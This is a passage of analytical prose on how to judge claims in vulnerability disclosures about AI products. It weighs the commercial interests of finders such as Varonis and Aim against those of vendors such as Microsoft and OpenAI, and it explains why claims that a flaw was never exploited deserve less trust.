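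Finders' commercial interest shows more in how they describe a flaw than in whether the flaw exists. Varonis listed far more data as exposed by SearchLeak than the email subject line it had demonstrated, and Aim used its EchoLeak report to advertise protection against the class of flaw it had named there. None of this is dishonest, but when a vendor confirms a flaw, it isn't confirming the finder's broader claims or advertising.

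A claim deserves more trust when it goes against the interests of the company making it. For example, Microsoft rated a flaw in its own product "Critical", and Check Point said that OpenAI had already found the problem it reported, which reduced Check Point's credit for the discovery. The claim that nobody used a flaw before it was fixed deserves less trust, because the vendor wants to reassure its customers and the finder wants to have caught the problem in time. Neither has much reason to look for victims.
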